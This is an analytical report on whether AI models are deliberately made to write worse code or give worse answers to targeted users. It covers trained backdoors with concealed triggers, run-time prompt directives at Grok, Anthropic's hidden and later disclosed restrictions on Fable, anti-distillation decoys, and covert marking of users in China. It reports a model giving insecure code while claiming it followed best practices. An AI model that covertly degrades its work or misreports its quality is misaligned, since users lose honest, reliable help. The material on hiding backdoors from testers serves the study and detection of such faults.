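An agency that wanted secrecy could do better with a strong effect and an obscure trigger. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase together with a particular company's name, so that the backdoor stays inactive during the developer's own tests. "Tibet" is an obvious trigger, because it's one of the first words a Western tester would try on a Chinese model. Deniability can explain why R1's effect was small, but not why anyone would choose that trigger.

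### What an order would demand of a company

Making the training data wouldn't be a serious obstacle. Tran's team used between about 13,600 and 32,700 examples for each of five flaws, all in Python, and had an AI model generate the programs they needed. Fewer can be enough, since He and Vechev managed with about 1,600 programs. An order covering several programming languages and many kinds of flaw might require more, but a large developer could produce the data automatically.

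The number of people who would have to know is less certain. Someone has to prepare the examples and get them into the training data, and someone else may review that data or test the finished model. Tran's team had six members, but one engineer with the right access could probably do most of the work. Schuster and colleagues point out that companies usually record who changed each line of their software but often don't keep a similar record for a model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives can often override security controls, while junior engineers who handle the data attract less attention.

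Colleagues might still notice the results. Tran and colleagues say in their abstract that one of their backdoors lowered scores on two standard coding tests by less than 5%, but their results show drops of 5.4 and 6.9 points for that model. Across all five flaws, the drops ranged from 2.5 to 11.6 points. Companies compete on such scores, so such a drop would probably lead someone to look for the cause. Outsiders would find the drop harder to spot because they would have no clean version of the model for comparison. Hu's results suggest that a developer might avoid the drop with a different method.

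Training on insecure code can have other side effects that reveal it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that became broadly misaligned after such training and were then trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. They looked almost normal on the eight standard questions. But when the system prompt resembled the original coding examples, a substantial share of one model's answers to two of the questions were still misaligned.

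The company would also have to keep the secret across releases. Each new model would need training on the bad examples again, unless it inherited the fault from an earlier one, and new staff would handle the data. If the examples named the targeted customers, anyone who read them could see what they were for.

Exposure would be especially damaging for a company that publishes its weights. It could quietly remove a backdoor from a hosted model when questions first arose, but researchers can keep testing downloaded copies of R1 with new methods for years. If an order were proven, the developer could lose its foreign customers, including those whose code was never affected.

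The state would risk diplomatic damage and retaliation, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that risk to restrain governments. An intelligence agency might still accept it and care little about a company's sales. Taking the risk would be easier to understand if the agency gained reliable access to an important target, but a gap as small as R1's wouldn't provide that.

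## System prompts, filters and switching to a weaker model

Training a model to do worse work takes many examples, and everyone who handles them has to keep quiet. But one employee can write an instruction that degrades the model's output at run time, and it can take effect immediately without changing the weights. xAI and Anthropic have both confirmed run-time directives of this kind, so the evidence for them is firmer than for any order carried out through training.

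### How run-time instructions work

The simplest method is to add a line to the system prompt. A company could write "give short answers to anyone who mentions a rival product", and the model would probably comply without further training.

A company can also use a classifier, a program that sorts requests or answers into categories such as "asks for malware". The software around the model can then block whatever the classifier flags, or rewrite it before it reaches the model or the user. A router can instead send the flagged request to a weaker model.

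Developers can also change the model while it runs. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Developers can also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) to produce a small add-on and load it only for flagged requests. He and Vechev built such an add-on to make code less secure.

| Method | What the user sees | How quickly a company can add or withdraw it |
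|---|---|---|
| Line in the system prompt | An ordinary answer | Minutes for either |
| Classifier that blocks | A refusal or an error message | Slow to build and test, quick to switch off |
| Classifier that rewrites | An ordinary answer, or one that changes on the screen | The same |
| Router to a weaker model | A complete answer, with a notice if the company provides one | Quick if the classifier and the weaker model already exist |
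| Steering vector or add-on | An ordinary answer of lower quality | Slow to prepare, quick to switch off |

### Grok's instructions about Musk, Trump and South Africa

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. VentureBeat reported that a user called Wyatt Walls published screenshots of Grok's internal prompts in February 2025. The prompts included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

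Chatbots sometimes invent a system prompt when a user asks for one, so the screenshots alone weren't conclusive. The Swedish site etn.se printed a Grok output that listed the same sentence among its instructions and gave the time as 3:41 a.m. on 23 February. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, then confirmed the change and, according to Fortune (2025), said an employee had made it without checking with anyone at the company. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin called it "obviously not in line with our values", The Decoder reported.

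Babuschkin also said that Musk wasn't involved at any point, according to the Latin Times. The prompt proves that someone gave the instruction, but the only evidence of who decided on it is xAI's own account.

The second case came to light on 14 May 2025, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok answered the question, then discussed attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

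It was clear from the odd replies that something had changed, but not what. The next day, xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It didn't name the person responsible. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as IT-Online reported, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to SpaceDaily.

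Both instructions slanted content, but neither told Grok to do worse technical work. The May change also spoiled some unrelated answers. Platformer reports that when someone asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary, it began discussing the South African topic. This could happen to anyone who asked, so it wasn't targeted degradation.

xAI does now have a public collection of Grok's prompts, but published prompts aren't a complete record. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI partly blamed a line telling it not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison found that this line wasn't in the history of the published prompts. He attributed such gaps to xAI's practice of updating the collection by hand.

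A model can also favour its owner without being told to. That same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison, the model inferred from being made by xAI that it should align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. If this explanation is right, the only directive involved was that prompt change, which reduced the bias.

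### Open restrictions on Claude

In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. Since the weights are the same, comparing the two shows how the safeguards affect quality.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Mythos scored 88% and Fable 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a classifier flagged the work and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished it. If these switches caused the entire 3.7-point gap, they lowered the score on the affected attempts by about 18 points (3.7 ÷ 0.209).

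Anthropic made 445 attempts with Mythos. If it made as many with Fable and all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.3 points. Someone who saw only the two averages couldn't have been confident that the products differed, even though a known rule had changed the model in a fifth of the attempts. The gap is also close to the smaller estimate for R1 and Tibet, 4.4 points. A directive can have a large effect on some requests but a small effect on average, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting the size of R1's gap.

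Anthropic tells users about the switches. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the main causes as offensive cybersecurity, much of biology with possible dangerous uses, attempts to copy the model, and some work on developing frontier language models. In Anthropic's apps, a notice explains the switch and a label shows which model answered. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The API blocks flagged requests by default and gives a reason, but developers can choose to have a weaker model answer.

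The restrictions also affect legitimate work. Anthropic calls them "intentionally broad" and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. It didn't publish a separate Fable score for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which models rebuild ordinary programs from their compiled versions, because its cyber classifiers block that kind of task. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as what the user types, so a document the user has never read can trigger a switch.

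Later models have similar rules. Anthropic may pass requests for exploits or penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) from Opus 5 or 5.5 to Opus 4.8, but users can still get help writing secure code.

People who prove who they are can get fuller access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans in August to expand vetted access, and Anthropic introduced three tiers in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* explains that individuals can apply only for the first, Defense Access. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", which therefore has some influence over who gets a model's full abilities.

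The tiers make a large difference. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks.

| Access | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| No verification | 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 |
| Red Team Access | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for its most capable cyber models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

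### The restriction Anthropic first kept out of sight

At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when one of Fable's restrictions affected them. The restriction covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. Anthropic would make Fable less effective on these requests by altering prompts or using steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, including an estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic's launch post listed the visible restrictions but left this one out.

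This is a documented order to degrade output, or very close to one. Anthropic described it as a limit on certain requests, but its stated aim was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards, so it was also aimed at a group. The model would still answer, but its answers would be deliberately worse. Nothing in the passage suggests that Anthropic meant to add security flaws or other errors, and it doesn't specify how much worse the answers would be.

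People learned about the restriction from a passage in a 319-page Anthropic document, not from Fable's answers. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". According to thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it replaced the hidden restriction with a visible switch to Opus 4.8 within 48 hours.

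There is a security argument for hiding a restriction. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that a visible block lets an attacker know when a disguised request has failed. Automated attacks can use this feedback to improve their disguises, whereas a slightly worse answer provides little feedback. However, the same argument would apply at least as well to restrictions on cyberattacks, which Anthropic made visible.

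Hiding a restriction also makes its mistakes hard to correct, because users can't report a false alarm they don't know about. One commenter on the post was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when Fable visibly switched to Opus 4.8. The work was still good, and the commenter wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. A cruder restriction might be easier to spot, since Anthropic says early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated reasoning failures.

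### Does a disclosed restriction count as targeted degradation?

Targeted degradation doesn't have to be secret, so announcing it doesn't exempt a company. A visible block doesn't count, because it is a refusal. Switching everyone who asks for an exploit to a weaker model doesn't count either, because the switch depends on the task and not on who is asking. The switch becomes targeted degradation when it depends on vetting. If a verified team and an unverified team send the same request, and only the unverified team is switched under a deliberate directive, that team gets worse work because of who it is.

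Mistaken flags can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. An ordinary programming job for an antivirus company might go to the weaker model because a project file describes malware, while the same job for a bakery wouldn't. Researchers could measure this with CrowdStrike's method, by changing only the customer or the accompanying files and recording which model answered.

Disclosure affects how we judge a restriction more than how we classify it. The same weak answer does more harm when the user believes it is the model's best work. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, apply for verification, try another company's model or check the answer more carefully. R1 gave the fictional Tibetan bank insecure code and an assurance that the code followed best practices, so a real bank would have had no reason to do any of those things.

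Anthropic published the first version of Fable's restriction but hid each use of it, so a careful reader of the system card would know that some answers might be weaker but not which ones. This was a particular problem for safety researchers, whose work can look much like frontier development. Publishing the rule was still better than complete secrecy, because critics could object to it and get it changed.

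The reason for a restriction matters too. Withholding cyberattack tools from strangers protects people outside the conversation. Giving rival developers less help might also protect the public, but it benefits Anthropic too. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research.

Fable's case makes secret orders to degrade output somewhat more plausible in general, since a leading developer was willing to give users worse answers without telling them. It is weak evidence about DeepSeek or Alibaba, because Anthropic's reasons for limiting help with frontier models wouldn't lead anyone to weaken payment code for a Tibetan bank.

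### Complaints about hidden restrictions

Some people in the security industry believe developers still use undisclosed restrictions. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini claim that companies weaken frontier models with "hidden guardrails" that make them quietly stop working for some security tasks. The three write for Hacktron, a firm that uses AI to find software flaws. They prefer Fable's outright blocks because users can at least tell they have been blocked.

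The evidence from Pedhapati and colleagues is thin. Hacktron had several models look for 15 known flaws in one web application. Claude Opus 4.8 found six, while Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.6 found 11. If each flaw is treated as an independent trial, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Pedhapati and colleagues say they aren't sure what caused the gap. They suggest that guardrails may have interfered, or that Opus may have dismissed real flaws because it reasoned for longer.

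Even if guardrails were responsible, they may not have been hidden. Anthropic had disclosed cyber safeguards on Opus 4.8 and offered verified users fewer interruptions. Hacktron could repeat the test with verified access to see whether the score rises. Hacktron has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells its own testing software and works with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 came first.

According to Goldman, developers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it perform worse. A drop in quality can come from a restriction, a cost saving or an ordinary bug, and users usually can't tell which from the answers alone.

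### Why run-time instructions can't explain CrowdStrike's results

Instructions added at run time could have contributed to Booz Allen's results if its team used only hosted models. There is no evidence that the hosts added any, but running the same model versions locally would test the possibility.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, treats R1 and Grok as examples of the same problem, in which imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results. But xAI could end the two Grok incidents by editing a prompt, whereas CrowdStrike tested R1's raw weights, so DeepSeek's prompts, filters and routers played no part in its results. A developer could build an add-on like the one for Fable into the weights before releasing them, but that would amount to fine-tuning.

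## Commercial and government pressure to serve some users worse

Chinese content law gives developers a reason to censor their models, but not to make them write bad code. Other pressures give companies a more direct reason to serve some users worse. A developer may want to stop rivals from copying its work, shut out users in a country where it doesn't sell, or spend less on producing answers. Governments also attach conditions to the models they buy. These pressures affect American companies at least as much as Chinese ones, and the best-documented cases are American.

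### Spoiling answers for rivals who copy them

Rivals can use distillation to copy a model's abilities without its developer's permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Banning accounts didn't stop the copying, because the resellers supplying access replaced each banned account.

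A developer has a reason to give bad answers to someone copying its model through its outputs, rather than ban them, because a banned copier knows it and opens another account, while one who gets bad answers may keep paying for them. Anthropic announced that it was developing safeguards to "reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation" and said they should work "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers".

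This is a stated policy of making output worse for one purpose, so its aim, at least, is targeted degradation. But Anthropic was still developing the safeguards and didn't say how they would work. The method matters because an answer can be much less useful to someone trying to copy the model while staying just as good for a reader. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Gemini usually shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. A rival can't train on the hidden steps, but the final answer needn't be any worse, though honest users also see only the summary. Putting deliberate mistakes into the answers would be far more serious, and Anthropic's wording could cover either method.

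Eleven days before Anthropic's similar statement, Google said it uses "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance", where the student is the copier's model. In one campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract its full reasoning. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. Google goes further than Anthropic by describing defences already in use, but it doesn't say whether they alter any answers, and withholding the reasoning would also make the student perform worse.

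OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described only how the company detects certain users. According to Semafor, OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to find users who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Semafor doesn't mention any measure that makes answers worse.

The most concrete evidence of a method comes from the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which the company published by mistake in March 2026. alex000kim (2026), a programmer who read the code, found a switch that made Claude Code request that Anthropic's servers add fake tools to the system prompt. Tools are actions that a model can take, such as searching a file, and the prompt describes each one. A rival that recorded the traffic and trained on it would teach its own model about tools that don't exist.

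These decoys damage the recording of a session more than the answer the user gets. An honest user might get a slightly worse result if Claude tried to use a fake tool, though alex000kim doesn't report this happening. The code proves that Anthropic built the mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism worked or how many sessions it affected.

By June, Anthropic was dealing with suspected copying more openly, since Fable 5's visible switches to Opus 4.8 also covered distillation attempts. Competition seems to have partly motivated the hidden restriction on frontier model development. In the system card, Anthropic refers to "competitive use safeguards" and notes that its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

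In a post quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic later explained why it had hidden this restriction. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one could target requests more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false alarms. Any company in a hurry could use the same reasoning to hide other restrictions.

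Measures against copying could also interfere with tests for targeted degradation. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one skill, and a study like CrowdStrike's fits that description. If a hosted model's answers got worse halfway through the study, the customers tested last would seem to get worse code. Researchers can prevent this by sending the prompts in random order.

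A Chinese model trained on spoiled answers could, in principle, also have faults that nobody in China ordered. Spoiled answers can't explain R1's results, because DeepSeek released R1 more than a year before Anthropic said it was developing these safeguards. They are also a poor explanation for Qwen3-Coder's results, since spoiled training data would probably make code worse for everyone, not mainly for Americans.

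### How Claude Code marked users in China

A company has to recognise a group's members before it can give them worse answers. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic released versions of Claude Code that secretly identified some users in China. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* describes the check, which a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 discovered.

The check applied to people who connected through a proxy, a server that relays their traffic. Claude Code checked whether the computer used the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone and whether the proxy's address pointed to a Chinese domain or AI lab. It recorded the result in the system prompt by changing the date format and the apostrophe in the phrase "Today's date is". Anthropic could read these changes without users seeing them. Anthropic had also scrambled the code that ran the check and left it out of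 the release notes.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, called the check an experiment to prevent unauthorised resale and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and would remove the check in the next release. Resale was a problem for Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude in China. The Washington Post found people selling $100-a-month subscriptions for as little as $12, according to Ars Technica (2026).

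Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted the Post as writing that Anthropic had "quietly deployed software to spy on China-based customers". On 8 July, China's industry ministry warned in its vulnerability database of "security backdoor vulnerabilities" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. It said these could send location and identity information to remote servers without consent. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputes the word "backdoor". The ministry meant a hidden channel in ordinary software, not behaviour trained into a model. The marks The Decoder described could carry only a few facts, such as a Chinese time zone or a link to an AI lab, so "identity" probably means a type of user rather than a name.

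None of this is evidence that marked users got worse output. Neither The Decoder nor Global Times reports any change in the answers these users received, though Global Times, which compared Claude Code to a Trojan horse, would have had a strong reason to report one. But the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because marked users didn't know about the mark and had no reason to compare their answers with anyone else's.

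The question is worth testing because the mark was in the system prompt, which Claude received along with the user's request. A developer could train a model to treat an odd apostrophe as a trigger, much as Tran and colleagues did with formatting style. Researchers could check by giving Claude the same coding tasks with each form of the sentence and comparing how often the code has flaws. Equal rates would count against a trigger in the model, but Anthropic could still treat marked accounts differently on its servers.

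Anthropic therefore had a way to mark suspected copiers and a way to spoil what they recorded, but there's no evidence that it linked the two. The conditions alex000kim lists for adding decoys don't include the user's location. One of them is a remote switch, however, and he doesn't say which users Anthropic turned it on for.

Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* reports that a start-up founder in Beijing lost access to Claude Code after Anthropic began asking some customers for a photo ID, though the cause is unconfirmed. Losing access altogether is closer to a refusal than to degradation.

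Other customers in China use "transfer stations", which buy access to Claude abroad and resell it, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. A reseller could pass off a cheaper model as Claude, so bad code from such a service wouldn't necessarily be Anthropic's doing.

LegitMichel777 could find the check because Claude Code runs on the customer's computer, where anyone with the skill can reverse-engineer it. A similar check on Anthropic's servers might never have been discovered. Anthropic lost some trust over the discovery, even without evidence of worse answers. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* reports that Alibaba ordered its staff to remove all Claude software from their computers.

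### What the US government asks of the models it buys

In July 2025, President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under this order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). That December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), by the president's budget director, explained how to apply them.

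The first principle requires a model to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second requires it to be a nonpartisan tool. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* explains that developers must not intentionally build in political or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

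Agencies must write these principles into new contracts and, where possible, existing ones. Suppliers that don't comply could lose their contracts, the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). National security systems are exempt, although the guidance encourages them to comply, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

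These are directives, because the government has power over its suppliers and is telling them how their models should behave. But they concern the content of answers, and neither principle requires worse work for anyone or clearly forbids it. A model could be accurate about history and neutral about politics and still write weaker code for a federal agency, as Qwen3-Coder did in Booz Allen's test. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own models. A vendor that checked only for political slant would miss this fault, as would China's official tests.

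If CrowdStrike is right that political training can make a model write worse code, there's no obvious reason the effect would be limited to Chinese politics. An American model retrained to remove views on diversity might write worse code for a civil rights charity. The pressure to retrain is probably weaker in the United States than in China, though. The American order covers only what federal agencies buy, so a company could sell those agencies a separate version, whereas the Chinese rules apply to services for the general public.

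A separate US order had a much more immediate effect on users. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, because of a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page about the models by the software vendor Bike4Mind. The order removed the models instead of weakening them, which users would almost certainly have noticed.

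Like the companies, the US government wants to stop Chinese developers from copying American models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an April 2026 White House memo that promised steps to help companies defend themselves, and a House bill to identify, punish and deter such copying. CNAS doesn't suggest that either would require companies to degrade their models' answers. But if a company did so, it would be hard to tell whether officials had asked for it, because the company already had its own reasons.

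Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some ways of preventing distillation might make American companies less competitive or take resources away from addressing other threats.

### Secret savings and ordinary bugs

Companies can often save money by giving worse answers, for example by shortening a model's reasoning or sending requests to a smaller model. They may be under more pressure to save, since Brockman says customers now care about price. When quality drops, users often suspect a secret downgrade.

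In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of a series of quality failures in Claude. It denied making Claude worse on purpose and blamed bugs. Outsiders could check part of this explanation by comparing answers from before and after a fix, but they could not see the internal logs and software changes that would distinguish a bug from a cost-saving measure. They also could not test a local copy, because Claude's weights are private.

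Even demonstrating a drop in quality takes preparation. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of a set of coding tasks, and a fault lowers this to 75%. A tester would need about 1,100 attempts from before the fault and another 1,100 during it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance threshold. Someone who starts testing after the first complaints has no earlier results for comparison.

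Ordinary bugs can also affect many people. alex000kim quotes a comment in the leaked Claude Code source about a fault in compaction, which shortens a long conversation so the model can continue it. Compaction had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, and 3,272 times in one of them. The failures wasted about 250,000 requests a day, so Anthropic made the software stop trying after three. An engineer presumably wrote the comment for colleagues, which makes it better evidence of an honest mistake than a public denial would be. But outsiders could read it only because Anthropic had leaked the code.

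Hidden restrictions make such denials harder to believe. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* warns that a company could widen one without outsiders noticing. Willison believes that Fable's was the first hidden restriction of this kind that Anthropic announced. If so, Anthropic had not yet announced one when it denied intent in 2025, and the same denial would be harder to believe now.

Cost is a poor explanation for CrowdStrike's results. A company trying to save money would more likely cut quality for long requests, at busy times or for customers on cheap plans. Writing a payment script for a bank in Tibet costs about the same as writing one for any other bank. When CrowdStrike ran R1's raw weights, DeepSeek wasn't providing the computing power, so it had nothing to save.

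## Behavioural signs of intent: sharp triggers and sameness across tasks

An order to degrade output, a side effect of censorship and an ordinary accident could each make a model write slightly worse code for one customer. To compare two of these explanations, we can divide the probability of the observed behaviour if one were true by its probability if the other were true. If this likelihood ratio is close to 1, the observation gives little reason to favour either explanation, however alarming it looks.

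### What a small gap is worth

The calculation uses odds:

odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation under an order ÷ probability under a side effect)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a change in a model's flaw rate comes from an order to degrade its output rather than from a side effect. They think the probability of a small shift is 0.1 under an order and 0.6 under a side effect, because an order would usually produce a bigger effect. The likelihood ratio is 1/6, so observing a small shift lowers the odds to 1 to 54. If these are the only two explanations, the probability of an order drops from 10% to about 2%.

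Someone who expects an agency to keep the effect small for deniability might raise the 0.1 to 0.4. The ratio is then 2/3 and the odds are about 1 to 13.5, a probability of about 7%, so the small gap still counts slightly against an order.

The probabilities of all possible results under an explanation must add up to 1, so anyone who thinks an order would probably produce a small gap must also think it less likely to produce a large one. A large gap in another model would then be weaker evidence of an order for them than for someone who had kept the 0.1.

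The starting odds matter just as much, and testing a model can't establish them. With the first set of numbers, someone who started at 1 to 1 would end at 1 to 6. But people who disagree about the starting odds can still agree on the ratio, so it makes sense to look for observations whose ratio is far from 1.

Three such signs, each three times as probable under an order as without one, would multiply the odds of an order by 27, turning 1 to 13.5 into 2 to 1, but only if the signs are independent under each explanation. Finding the same fault in both English and Chinese would add little evidence beyond finding it in one, because the same weights produce both.

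### How often quality differs without an order

How surprising a gap in output quality is depends on how often such gaps appear when nobody ordered them, and they are common. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers than with no biography.

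Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It gave significantly less accurate answers to highly educated Iranians on both sets of questions, but not to highly educated Chinese users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference between countries for highly educated users.

There is no known request from the American government that Anthropic give Iranians worse answers, though someone who saw only the Iranian result might suspect one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest more ordinary causes. The training text may contain prejudices about foreigners. The people who rate answers during training may also reward answers that confirm their own mistakes, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. Claude's refusals don't look much like foreign policy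 either, since the subjects it avoided with some users included anatomy and women's health as well as nuclear power and weapons.

Those models are now old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the biographies were caricatures. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used realistic requests in *Lost in Translation*. They took prompts that people had written in Chinese and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the answers out of five.

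Less fluent prompts got worse answers. For each one-point rise on a four-point scale for an aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary, the answer's rating rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points. The models copied poor organisation and weak vocabulary, but not spelling mistakes. The effect is small, and the rating model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55). But the effect appeared across several types of writing task, and it's very unlikely that the developers of all these models had instructions to produce it.

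*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found similar gaps in code. All ten models tested wrote more vulnerable code as the prompts became less well formed. The rate of flaws in which a program's protective mechanism fails rose from 31.9% to 38.0%. This 6.1-point rise is larger than the smaller estimate for R1 and Tibet, even though the prompts didn't need to name a political group. The rise was much greater for flaws that depend on a program's logic.

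The comparison with Tibet is imperfect because a poorly written prompt makes the task less clear, while "based in Tibet" does not. Still, gaps of a few percentage points can clearly arise without a directive. Even FDD acknowledges that Western models could show small declines in quality.

### How sharp the trigger is

A sharp boundary between groups that get bad code and similar groups that don't would suggest a deliberate directive. If an engineer trained a model to write bad code for a list of targets, we might expect bad code for "Falun Gong" but normal code for a similar movement that wasn't on the list. If the model had instead learned a general negative association with groups that Beijing condemns, the effect should fade gradually as groups become less similar to Falun Gong.

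Experiments with planted backdoors show that this test is less reliable than it sounds, because inputs other than the exact trigger can often activate a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often still work. In some models, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the original phrase was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that replacing the trigger with different words could also set off the harmful behaviour.

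Other planted triggers are sharper. In an experiment from *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the phrase "tell me seriously" worked 99% of the time, but "seriously" alone worked only 21% of the time. So a blurred boundary doesn't rule out a planted trigger, and the sharpness probably depends on how the attacker trained the model.

Similar wording is also different from similar meaning. If "Falun" alone made a model write worse code, that would match Microsoft's partial triggers. A description such as "the spiritual movement that Li Hongzhi founded" shares no words with "Falun Gong", so a model that reacted to both would have to be responding to who the group is. To learn whether planted backdoors usually extend to such descriptions, a researcher would need to plant one and then try the description, because tests of partial triggers don't measure this.

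Sharp triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied code models trained on clean data and searched automatically for words that would push a model towards a chosen wrong answer. Such words were common across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer, and they also affected large models such as DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5.

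Chen and colleagues call these words natural backdoors and trace them partly to biased training data. If a variable name happens to appear mostly in faulty programs, for example, a model may learn to treat the name as a sign of a fault. They tested models on finding defects and on searching, summarising and repairing code, so the results may not carry over fully to writing new programs. But the results show that a model can react to a single word without anyone intending it.

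Natural backdoors had weaker effects than planted ones, so a trigger's strength may be better evidence of intent than its sharpness. If naming Falun Gong raised the rate of flawed code to 90% while naming a similar movement had no effect, a deliberate directive would be a serious possibility. A rise of a few percentage points for the exact name would be unsurprising under any of the explanations.

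Planted faults can also spread beyond their triggers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that training a model to do something harmful after a trigger can make its other behaviour worse. An order to degrade code written for Falun Gong could therefore make code slightly worse for other customers too.

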